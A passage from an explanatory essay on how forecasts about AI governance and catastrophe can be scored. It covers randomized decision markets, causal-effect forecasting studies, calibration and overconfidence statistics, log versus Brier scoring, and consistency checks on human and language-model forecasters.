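Chen and colleagues solve this by making the decision partly random and dividing each score by the probability of the manager's choice. Suppose the favorite gets the job 95% of the time and the other candidate 5%. If A is the favorite, the expert's improvement is worth 0.01/0.95 with a 95% chance of being scored, which averages 0.01. If A is not the favorite, it is worth 0.01/0.05 with a 5% chance, which also averages 0.01. The expert therefore gains nothing by changing who gets hired, and the lie about B now lowers the expert's score by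 (0.80 − 0.69)² = 0.0121 on average.

In the general proof, the probability of each choice likewise cancels out, so the expected payment is the sum of what the expert would earn in ordinary markets, one for each choice. Chen and colleagues also proved that such incentives for honesty are impossible if any option has no chance of being chosen. The guarantee applies to each forecast separately, so someone who forecasts several times could still mislead other forecasters and profit from correcting them later.

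The remedy is expensive when the random chance is small. With a 1% chance, the organizer has to multiply some payments by 100, and the largest possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. A larger chance means more often choosing the option that looks worse. For control of AI, that could mean knowingly accepting the arrangement that forecasters considered more likely to end in catastrophe.

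Hanson has suggested less harmful versions. A government could roll two dice and, if both showed one (a 1 in 36 chance), toss a coin to decide the policy. Traders would forecast what happens in that case. The government could also randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made, since leaving things alone at random usually does less harm than changing them at random.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that tossing a coin in 5% of cases would weaken the link between approval and a strong economy by only 5%. The objection holds when prices cover both random and ordinary decisions, but Hanson's randomization avoids it because traders forecast only what follows a coin toss.

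Manipulation is a more serious worry for randomized decisions. In the critique's example, two companies compete for a contract. A coin flip decides 1% of cases, and the bets count only in those. In the rest, officials pick the company with the higher price about 80% of the time. A bad company that bids up its own price wins the contract through the officials 79% of the time and puts its money at risk only 0.5% of the time. It could stake nearly 160 times the contract's value and still break even on average. An AI company hoping to become the only national project would have a similar reason to make a single project look safer.

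*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding the coin toss by scoring forecasts for every option against something observable that stands in for the true result, such as other people's forecasts. The experts' scores then no longer depend on the decision. The 2022 tournament did something similar when it rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers about dates after 2030. But these scores reward agreement with the proxy, so if everyone else makes the same mistake about diffuse control, a person who avoids it will score badly.

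### What could anyone randomize?

Researchers cannot randomly assign worlds to concentrated or diffuse control. Even if they could, they would need roughly 370 worlds of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 6% and a 2% risk of a seizure of power, using the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Governments are also unlikely to let chance decide. One participant in *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, an online exchange about these markets, points out that randomizing gives causal estimates only for the actions of people who agree to randomize. Someone who wants to know what would happen if Apple sued them cannot make Apple decide by coin toss. Similarly, the United States could randomize some of its own decisions about AI, but it could not make China do so.

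Smaller parts of the causal stories are easier to test. Konwinski thinks outside scientists should be able to work on frontier systems. If a laboratory had more applicants than places, it could choose by lottery and compare how many serious flaws the winners and losers found. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI tools for finding software flaws tend to favor defenders. A government could give such tools to randomly chosen hospitals and schools and count later break-ins.

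A company could also test a release policy by randomly choosing which customers get a new ability first and comparing reports of misuse. This wouldn't work for a model released for anyone to download, because the customers who got it first could pass it to the others. Similarly, if a regulator randomly chose companies for surprise inspections, the others might become more careful because they expected to be next, and the trial would then underestimate the effect of inspections.

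Countries are too few and too different for a useful lottery, so researchers would have to compare what governments chose to do. For example, when the United States suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it left one group with access and one without. Comparing them might show how quickly foreign users found substitutes. But governments restrict models when they are worried, so comparing countries or periods with and without restrictions could repeat the crisis problem.

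These trials would give evidence about racing, oversight and misuse, but each would support or weaken only one step in an argument. Giving researchers access by lottery might show that outside access uncovers more flaws, but the same access might also make it easier for spies to steal the model. Someone would still have to combine the results and judge how they would change if one project controlled everything.

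### How well do people forecast causal effects?

Nobody can score a forecast of what concentrating AI would cause, but economists have scored causal forecasts on other subjects by asking people to predict the results of randomized trials.

The economist David Rhys Bernard describes one such study in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a Manifund funding proposal with a later progress report. He notes that most forecasting research is about what the world will look like, while people who want to improve the world need to know what difference an action will make. His forecasters saw early results from seven trials, typically about two years in, and predicted the results after five to ten years. The trials had already been running for years, so Bernard did not have to wait that long to score the predictions.

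The study collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people. Academics and experienced forecasters were both more accurate than members of the public. Experienced forecasters also beat academics on the main measure, a log score based on the whole range of effects people thought possible, but were no better than academics at naming the single most likely effect. Their advantage came at least partly from giving more realistic ranges.

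But neither academics nor experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks, and every group was overconfident. Forecasting tips and more details about the program or the place did not noticeably improve accuracy. The comparison between forecasters and academics needs some caution because Bernard recruited fewer than the 30 forecasters he had hoped for. By 2023 he had spent $1,100 on them, enough for about 11 people at the planned rate of $50 an hour for two hours.

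*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) reports more encouraging findings from a larger set of projects. It covers all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a website for predicting social science results. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted well which effects would be large and which small.

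Academics did better than non-academics, though expertise in the particular field did not help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Some forecasters did well across many studies, so skill in predicting effects seems to be partly general.

When forecasts are informative but too large, DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking them and giving more weight to forecasters with good records. If true effects have averaged half of what people predicted, a forecast that a program will raise test scores by 0.20 standard deviations should be reduced to 0.10. This correction requires many past results to compare with forecasts, and no such collection exists on the effects of who controls AI.

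People also overestimate effects even after being warned. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, doctoral students, faculty and policy practitioners predicted the effect of a program. The researchers told a random subset that an earlier pilot had found no effect. The forecasters were too optimistic, and the news barely changed their answers. People who called themselves experts in the area were especially resistant to it.

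This was a single trial, so it can't show how experts usually respond to bad news. Together with the finding about confidence, it is still a reason to be wary when an AI expert is very sure what a policy will do. It doesn't favor either arrangement, because advocates of both predict that their own proposal will work.

The surrogate index, discussed in the previous section, had the opposite fault in *Estimating long-term treatment effects*, where its estimates were mostly too low. The difference might come partly from the choice of programs and outcomes. But it means that no single correction works for all causal forecasts, because the right one depends on the forecasting method.

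### How far a trial resembles a change in who controls AI

Forecasting the trials was easier in several ways than forecasting the effects of concentrated AI. Researchers had defined the program and the outcome in advance. In Bernard's study, forecasters knew the early results and had to predict only a few more years ahead. Many similar programs had run before, so forecasters could start from the usual size of such effects. No country has ever concentrated control of superintelligence, so anyone forecasting its effects has no past outcomes to start from.

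Trials also usually compare small changes, such as training people in some villages, while the rest of society stays the same. But a merger of Western AI projects might lead a foreign power to speed up its own AI program, prepare sabotage or steal the merged project's technology. Forecasters of AI control therefore have to predict other people's reactions as well as the policy's direct effects.

Trials are harder to forecast than AI questions in one respect, because many social programs have effects close to zero and forecasters have to distinguish small benefits from none. The choice of who controls AI could make an enormous difference, which might be easier to predict. But the size of the difference doesn't help much if people can't tell its direction, and even Forethought's careful comparison left the direction very unclear.

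Some AI questions are much more like the trials. One is whether a lottery for research access leads to more discovered flaws, which has a defined program, a comparison group and a result within a year or two. The average of many forecasts might be quite informative there, if somebody adjusted it for the usual optimism. There would be much less reason to trust the same people's forecasts of what would happen if one government controlled all frontier AI.

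Researchers can still make those broader forecasts clearer. They could ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss on January 1, 2030 decides whether the leading projects merge, rather than asking for the chance of catastrophe if control is concentrated. Because a crisis can't affect the coin, the answers would show what forecasters think a merger would cause. Researchers could also ask separately about worlds that were already in crisis on that date and worlds that were calm. Nobody would score the answers, but critics could see whether two forecasters disagreed about the effects of a merger or about the conditions in which it would happen.

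## How many resolved forecasts does it take to expose overconfidence?

One resolved forecast may not show whether the forecaster was overconfident. Someone who was 95% sure and wrong may have been unlucky. More resolved forecasts help separate overconfidence from bad luck. How many it takes depends on how overconfident the forecaster is and how closely the questions are related.

### What one miss is worth

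Statisticians compare two explanations with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a person who often says they are 95% sure is either calibrated and right 95% of the time, or overconfident and right only 80% of the time. A miss has a 20% chance if they are overconfident and a 5% chance if they are calibrated, so it favors overconfidence by 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1. A hit favors calibration by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1, so it takes about eight hits to cancel one miss.

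An observer multiplies their starting odds by the ratio. If they first thought the two explanations equally likely, one miss would raise the chance that the person is overconfident from 50% to 80%, while one hit would lower it only to 46%.

When questions are independent, their ratios multiply, so it is easier to add the logarithms. If the person is really right 80% of the time, each question adds on average:

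0.8 × ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.05) = −0.137 + 0.277 = 0.140

Evidence of 20 to 1 would take an observer from 50% to about 95% sure that the person is overconfident. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, and each question adds an average of 0.140, so reaching that level takes about 3.00/0.140, or 21 questions, on average.

Milder overconfidence takes many more questions to expose. If the person is right 90% of the time, each question adds 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.95) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.0207 on average, so exposing the overconfidence takes about 145 questions. The table gives the figures for someone who always says 95%.

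| How often the person is right | One miss favors "overconfident" by | One hit favors "calibrated" by | Questions for expected evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 to 1 | 1.58 to 1 | 5 |
| 70% | 6 to 1 | 1.36 to 1 | 9 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.19 to 1 | 21 |
| 90% | 2 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 | 145 |

These numbers are averages, and by chance it can take more questions to expose overconfidence. Someone who is right 80% of the time will miss about four questions out of 21, which gives evidence of only 14 to 1. Passing 20 to 1 takes at least five misses, which has a 41% chance of happening. With 45 questions, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 rises to 82%.

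A calibrated person would miss five or more of the 21 questions only about three times in a thousand, so the test rarely mislabels them as overconfident. Showing that someone is calibrated takes more questions than showing that someone is overconfident, because each correct forecast is only weak evidence. It takes about 32 questions before the expected evidence favors 95% accuracy over 80% by 20 to 1.

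### When the questions share a cause

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, meaning that being right about one doesn't change the chance of being right about another. Forecasts about AI often aren't independent, because one development can decide many of them.

If each pair of results has a correlation of ρ, then n questions carry about as much information about a person's accuracy as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.3, that is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20/6.7, or about three. Even a thousand such questions would be worth only 3.3 independent ones, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ. Getting the equivalent of 21 independent questions requires a correlation below about 0.05.

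Spreading the questions over unrelated subjects works much better. Suppose someone answers four questions on each of five subjects, with a correlation of 0.3 within a subject and none between subjects. Each group of four counts as 4/1.9, or about 2.1, independent questions, so the 20 together count as about 10.5.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to four results that AI systems went on to achieve. If the four were independent, these forecasts would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, that all of them would happen. In that case, the superforecasters would seem to have been badly overconfident.

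But the rapid improvement of AI models drove all four results. If a forecaster thought that either all of them would happen or none would, the chance of getting all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The forecasters' chance of all four was therefore between 1 in 43 and 1 in 32,000, depending on how closely they thought the results were linked.

The comparison with the tournament's experts, who gave the four results higher probabilities, also depends on whether the results were independent. If they were, the results were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If a single trend decided all four, the ratio could be as low as 8.6/2.3, or less than 4 to 1.

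People also singled out these four questions from the tournament's 38 resolved questions after seeing the answers. A critic who had picked out the climate questions instead would have concluded that forecasters expect too much technical progress. If a calibrated forecaster answered 38 independent questions, each with a 2.3% chance of a particular kind of surprise, the chance of at least one such surprise would be 1 − 0.977³⁸, or 59%.

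One can reasonably defend looking at the AI questions separately, because people interested in AI would have chosen them anyway. Someone who had announced in 2022 that they would check the AI questions first would not need to adjust for having picked them. Even then, the four results are better evidence that superforecasters made one large mistake about the speed of AI than that they are overconfident in general.

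Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic had the same weakness. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes a survey in which experts gave ranges for four quantities, each meant to have a 75% chance of containing the true figure. On average, an expert's ranges contained fewer than half of the true figures. Deaths and infections by the end of the year were much higher than most of the experts had predicted. Since more infections lead to more deaths, the four answers were closer to one test of the experts than to four. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, by contrast, experts had predicted worse outcomes than occurred. Errors in opposite directions in two epidemics are better evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow than errors on many questions about one epidemic.

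### Two thousand security officials

Larger studies combine many people's answers, so they can measure a group's overconfidence even when no member has answered enough questions to be judged alone. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Some statements were forecasts, but most were about current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

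Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence canceled the benefit of that knowledge. 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer. The most certain officials also tended to be the least accurate.

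The officials also tended to assign too high a probability to whatever statement they were shown. Friedman gave some of them one version of a question and others the reverse, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010 or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. This kind of error can be detected without knowing the right answers.

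Before taking the survey, a random subset of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier groups had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest, and nearly all of the improvement came from more cautious answers. They still scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. They took the survey immediately after the reading, so the study didn't measure how long the benefit lasts.

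Friedman acknowledges that people put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so the results measure the officials' intuitions. Studies of professional intelligence forecasts have found mixed results. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that 199 American intelligence judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. Review by colleagues or a professional culture of caution might explain the difference, but so might the choice of questions.

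### Tournament forecasters and economists

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, were much less overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about three percentage points. Confidence and accuracy rose together as more information came in.

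The project was designed to produce good forecasts and gave forecasters regular scores and feedback. It also gave some of them, chosen at random, about an hour of training in using base rates, averaging several opinions and avoiding common biases. Training halved their overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced overconfidence to one point.

The project's forecasters were only slightly overconfident on average, but their most confident forecasts were further off. Friedman reports that events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. The people who cause most concern in the AI debate are very sure, so this figure is more relevant to them than the average.

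The half-million forecasts covered only 344 questions. If Greece unexpectedly left the euro, for example, thousands of forecasts would be wrong at once. The study therefore measures the forecasters' calibration much less precisely than half a million independent results would. Friedman's study, which used just over 250 questions, has the same limitation.

Don Moore also worked on *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a study of economists' predictions since 1968. In the survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, economists divide 100% among several ranges for a figure such as next year's growth. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the study covered 16,559 forecasts and found that the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they put 100% on one range, they were right about two-thirds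 of the time. Being right 23% of the time may be respectable when there are many ranges to choose from, so the problem is mainly their overconfidence.

These economists forecast for a living and regularly learn how their predictions turned out. More experienced ones were right more often but also more confident, so experience did not make them better calibrated.

A separate analysis of the same survey found that the economists' overconfidence depended on how far ahead they were forecasting. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) compared the squared errors of forecasts from 1982 to 2022 with the variance that the economists' own probabilities implied. For forecasts between one and two years ahead, the squared errors were two to four times as large as that variance. For forecasts less than a year ahead, they were smaller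 than the variance, so the economists were underconfident.

If errors follow a bell curve and squared errors are four times as large as the forecasts implied, a range meant to contain the truth 90% of the time contains it only about 59% of the time. If squared errors are twice as large, the range contains the truth about 76% of the time. But the estimates for longer horizons are imprecise. The evidence of overconfidence is statistically clear for growth only beyond six quarters, and for inflation it isn't clear at any horizon.

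### Who is most overconfident, and about what?

The table estimates how many independent questions would expose a person who was as overconfident as these groups, again with expected evidence of 20 to 1. The first row comes from Tetlock's twenty-year study of political experts. The last comes from *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, where Soll, Palley and colleagues note that ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time contain it as little as 50% of the time.

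| Group or task | Stated confidence | How often right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political experts | 90% | About 70% | 19 |
| National security officials | 90% | 57% | 8 |
| Good Judgment Project forecasters | 95% | About 85% | 43 |
| Professional economic forecasters | 53% on average | 23% | 16 |
| People giving ranges, in the worst cases | 90% | 50% | 6 |

The groups answered different questions, so the table can't show that officials are by nature worse than tournament forecasters. Friedman gave one of the surveys to 775 people recruited online, who were about as overconfident as the officials. This fairer comparison suggests that a career in national security does little to improve calibration.

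In the COVID-19 survey, experts were more accurate and less overconfident than non-experts, and they also did better than non-experts who were good with numbers. But the experts were still overconfident, so a person's knowledge of AI is not enough to show that the forecasts they make with 95% confidence come true about 95% of the time. The evidence for training and regular scoring is stronger, at least for short-range questions.

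People seem to be most overconfident when they are nearly certain, when they have to give a range for an unknown quantity, and when they look more than a year ahead. The officials Friedman studied were also more overconfident about forecasts than about facts, though the forecasts may have been harder. None of these studies scored confidence in forecasts that looked several decades ahead. The economists' results give some reason to expect more overconfidence in such forecasts, but the economists forecast at most two years ahead.

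Forecasts about political power also often err consistently in one direction. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that experts on democracy gave harmful events an average chance of about 45% across four surveys, but only 22% happened. These experts were too pessimistic, but a forecast of 45% is hardly confident. Lowering every probability could correct for pessimism, but moving them all toward 50%, as one might to correct for overconfidence, would make these forecasts slightly worse. The distinction matters for AI because many of the feared outcomes, such as rigged elections and seizures of power, are also harmful political events.

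### How one nuclear war reverses a ranking

For rare disasters, even a long forecasting record can depend on whether a single event happens. In 1997, as part of Tetlock's long-range project, 34 people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts on nuclear proliferation averaged 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others averaged 13% and 18%. No one used a nuclear weapon in combat, so the experts scored better.

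Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out. The table gives the average scores for the 10- and 25-year forecasts combined.

| History | Brier, experts | Brier, others | Log, experts | Log, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war by 2022 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

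The experts fall behind in both imaginary histories. An early war hurts their scores more because both of their forecasts fail, while after a later war their ten-year forecast is still correct. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this reversal is a matter of logic, because a disaster always does more harm to the scores of the group that thought it less likely.

The same logic makes the experts' real-world victory weaker evidence of skill. They won because they were less worried and nothing happened, which could have been luck. Tetlock and colleagues add that nobody will ever know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

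The experts' record also doesn't help with forecasts for the rest of the century, because their long-range forecasts were nearly the same as the other participants'. The experts put the chance of nuclear war at 29% within 50 years and 40% within 100 years, and the other participants put it at 30% and 42%.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for disasters of this kind. Under the Brier score, the experts gain 0.05 on the others if there is no war and lose 0.12 if there is an early one, so the loss is a little more than twice the gain. Under the log score, they gain 0.12 and lose 0.58, nearly five times as much. The log score therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a catastrophe.

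Brier and log scores differ more when probabilities are very small. Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. That hundredfold difference could decide how much a government spends on prevention. If the catastrophe happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

The log scores differ by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, because the catastrophe was 100 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. In general, the difference between two people's total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts, as long as the questions are independent or the forecasts account for earlier results. Unlike Brier scores, log scores therefore directly measure how strongly the outcomes support one person's forecasts over the other's.

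But the log score also depends heavily on how small probabilities are recorded. The 1997 participants had rounded many small chances down to zero, which would incur an infinite penalty if the event happened, so Tetlock and colleagues counted each zero as 1%. That limited the penalty to 4.6, whereas counting zeros as 0.1% would have limited it to 6.9. Anyone who plans to use log scores for AI disasters should let forecasters state very small probabilities from the start.

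### What one claim about 2050 could reveal

Suppose someone says today that they are 95% sure no small group will use AI to seize control of a major country's government by the end of 2050. Judges could resolve this claim, unlike a claim about which arrangement of AI power is safer, but they would have only one result.

If the person is right, the result favors "calibrated" over "right 80% of the time" by 1.2 to 1. An observer who was 80% sure beforehand that the person was overconfident, perhaps from reading the calibration studies, would still be 77% sure. Greater confidence would hardly help, because even complete certainty would raise the ratio only to 1/0.80, or 1.25 to 1.

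If the person is wrong, the same observer would go from 80% to 94% confident that the person is overconfident. Most of that confidence would come from what the observer already believed about forecasters in general. The 4 to 1 ratio also depends on comparing a claimed accuracy of 95% with a suspected accuracy of 80%. If the suspected accuracy were 90%, a miss would favor overconfidence by only 2 to 1.

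One miss is much stronger evidence of overconfidence when the stated confidence was more extreme. If the person had said 99%, a miss would favor their being right 80% of the time over their being right 99% of the time by 0.20/0.01, or 20 to 1. At 99.9%, the ratio would be 200 to 1. A single resolved forecast can therefore expose overconfidence in someone who was almost certain and wrong, but not in someone who was only very confident.

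Comparing two people's forecasts can also help. Suppose one person gave a claim a 95% chance and a rival gave it 40%. If the claim came true, that would favor the first person's forecast by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. If it proved false, that would favor the rival's by 0.60/0.05, or 12 to 1. Either result would be evidence about which forecast was better, but not about why power had or hadn't been seized.

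Adding more people who agree doesn't add more tests. If a hundred advocates each give a claim a 95% chance and it fails, all hundred are wrong because of one event, and they may have copied their reasoning from each other. Their shared mistake would be evidence against the view they held in common, but only about as much as one person's miss.

Someone who wants their confidence tested sooner could answer several dozen questions that resolve by 2030. If the questions are all about AI, one trend may decide most of them. Questions about elections, epidemics and prices would be closer to independent, but someone well calibrated on those subjects could still be overconfident about AI. A mixture would at least show, twenty years before the claim itself resolves, whether events the person considers 95% likely generally happen about 95% of the time.

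## Can overconfidence be shown before the outcome is known?

Even a few dozen short-range questions take years to resolve, but some tests of confidence can be done without knowing any outcomes. They involve checking whether different people's forecasts conflict, or whether one person's forecasts conflict with each other. A conflict shows that at least one forecast is wrong, though usually not which one.

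### When two camps disagree

Suppose one camp gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 10%. Whatever happens, one camp gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the other gets 0.81, for an average of 0.41. Two people who knew nothing and both said 50% would average 0.25, so we know before the outcome that the two camps will do worse on average.

The average Brier score of two forecasts equals the score of their midpoint plus the square of half the gap between them. If one camp says 90% and the other says 10%, the midpoint is 50%, which scores 0.25, and half the gap is 0.4, which adds 0.16. The added 0.16 is the same whatever the outcome, so it applies even to claims that nobody can ever check, such as what would have happened if control of AI had been diffuse. But both camps must mean the same thing by the claim. If one means "safer from terrorists" and the other means "safer from dictators",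 both can be right.

The calculation doesn't show which camp is overconfident. Suppose the first camp gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance and the second gives each a 10% chance. If 70 happen, the first camp is off by 20 percentage points and the second by 60. If 50 happen, both are off by 40. Their errors must add up to at least 80 points, but nobody can tell how large each camp's error is until the outcomes are known.

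Two people can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event if they have different private information. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%. One finds evidence that is nine times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't, and moves to 90%. The other finds different evidence that points just as strongly the other way, and moves to 10%. Both have reasoned well. If the two findings are independent, they cancel out once the analysts share them, and both analysts should return to 50%. If they stay at 90% and 10% after sharing, private information no longer explains their disagreement.

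Superforecasters and AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction after months of argument. A later project brought together skeptics and people worried about AI, and each side understood the other's case fairly well. Information that governments and AI companies keep secret might still justify some disagreement among insiders, but most of the gap between these groups probably comes from different starting assumptions or from weighing the same arguments differently.

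The Brier calculation is also nearly useless for small probabilities. In the paired project, the worried group's final median for an existential catastrophe was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The first is more than 160 times the second, but half the gap is only about 0.10, so the disagreement adds just 0.01 to their average Brier score. The log score is more sensitive to this gap. If the catastrophe happened, the two forecasts would average a penalty of 4.17, while their midpoint would get 2.30.

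### Forecasts that don't fit together

One person's forecasts can also conflict with each other. A 1% chance of nuclear war every year compounds to 63.4% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two mistaken shortcuts, adding the yearly risks to get 100% and averaging them to get 1%. Someone who forecasts 1% for each year and 1% for the century has made a mistake, but this doesn't show whether the yearly estimate is too high or the century estimate is too low.

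The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war allow a rough check. The table compares each group's average forecasts with those implied by its ten-year forecast if the risk stays constant.

| Period | Experts' forecast | Implied by their 10-year forecast | Others' forecast | Implied by their 10-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | – | 13% | – |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
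| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' figures fit together well and the others' don't, but group averages can mislead. Suppose half of a group gives a 0% chance over ten years and the other half gives 26%, for an average of 13%. Even if everyone compounds their own figure correctly, the group's average for a century is only 48%.

Tetlock and colleagues avoided this problem by checking individual forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to borders. They took each person's five-year forecast and calculated what it implied for 10 and 25 years. A 20% chance in five years compounds to 36% in 10 years and 67% in 25, while simple addition gives 40% and 100%. On average, people's answers were eight percentage points from the compounded figures and ten from the sums. When the five-year forecast was 10% or more, the later ones were mostly too low, as if people had trouble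 moving away from their first number.

The nuclear experts came closest to the compounded figures and were also more accurate than the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that more coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because their statistical analysis found no significant effect of expertise on how closely people followed the compounding rule. The answer scale also made some consistent forecasts look inconsistent. Someone who thought the five-year risk was 3% had to round it to zero, which implies zero risk over 25 years, but a steady 3% risk every five years compounds to 14%.

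A forecaster can also reject the assumption that risk is constant. Someone who expects AI to be most dangerous in the 2030s and safer afterward should give a lower probability for the century than compounding implies. Whatever a forecaster assumes about risk over time, the chance of an event by 2050 can't be lower than its chance by 2040, but this is a weaker test than compounding.

Forecasts must also be consistent across conditions. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance under concentrated control and a 12% chance otherwise can't give it 20% overall, because the overall figure must be a weighted average of the two.

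### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

Researchers can run thousands of such consistency checks on AI systems, which don't tire and don't remember earlier answers unless someone supplies them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight language models on ten rules of probability, with and without instructions to reason step by step. They generated related questions, asked each one separately and measured how badly the answers conflicted.

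Paleka and colleagues' main measure treats forecasts as prices for bets. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for the same contract on the Republicans. It would then have spent $1.20 to win at most $1. The measure scores each conflict between forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, in a type of market where errors in prices near 0 or 100% are especially costly.

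For example, the chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. Answers of 50% and 60% miss that total by ten points, and so do answers of 89% and 1%. On this measure, the first pair scores about 0.010 and the second about 0.057, which is more than five times as bad. The heavier penalty near 0% and 100% is useful for forecasts of AI disasters, where a few points can separate a small risk from a negligible one.

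More consistent models also had better Brier scores. For some rules about conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9, while for other rules consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. This suggests that researchers could rank forecasters on distant questions without waiting for answers. However, the questions with known answers all resolved within a few months, and a stronger model may be better at both logic and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will provide a longer test.

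Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's answers until they satisfied certain consistency rules. The answers still broke other rules as often as before, and their accuracy, measured by Brier score, did not improve. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, report that AI forecasters still contradict themselves, and that moving their answers to the nearest consistent set can make them less accurate. Using a second model to read the reasoning behind each forecast and reconcile the conflicts improved both consistency and accuracy. The benefit seems to come from finding out why two answers conflict.

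People can give conflicting probabilities when only the format of the question changes. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of results from its 2022 tournament pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test this. Anyone who publishes a tiny probability of an AI catastrophe should check that they would give the same answer as odds and as a percentage.

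A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. For example, someone who gives a fair coin a 99% chance of heads and a 1% chance of tails is consistent.

### Changing one's mind too much

A forecaster who keeps swinging between near-certainty and doubt is probably overconfident when nearly certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this idea into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in the forecast. For a rational forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

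In one example, someone watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads. The forecast starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Half the time the first toss is tails and the forecast drops to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, equal to the initial uncertainty.

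The proof is short. If a forecast changes from p to r, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r).

Rational forecasters can't expect to revise their forecasts in a particular direction, because anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. Given p, the average of p − r is therefore zero, and so is the average of the whole expression. When the expression's average is positive, forecasts have tended to move back toward 50%, which means that they were too extreme.

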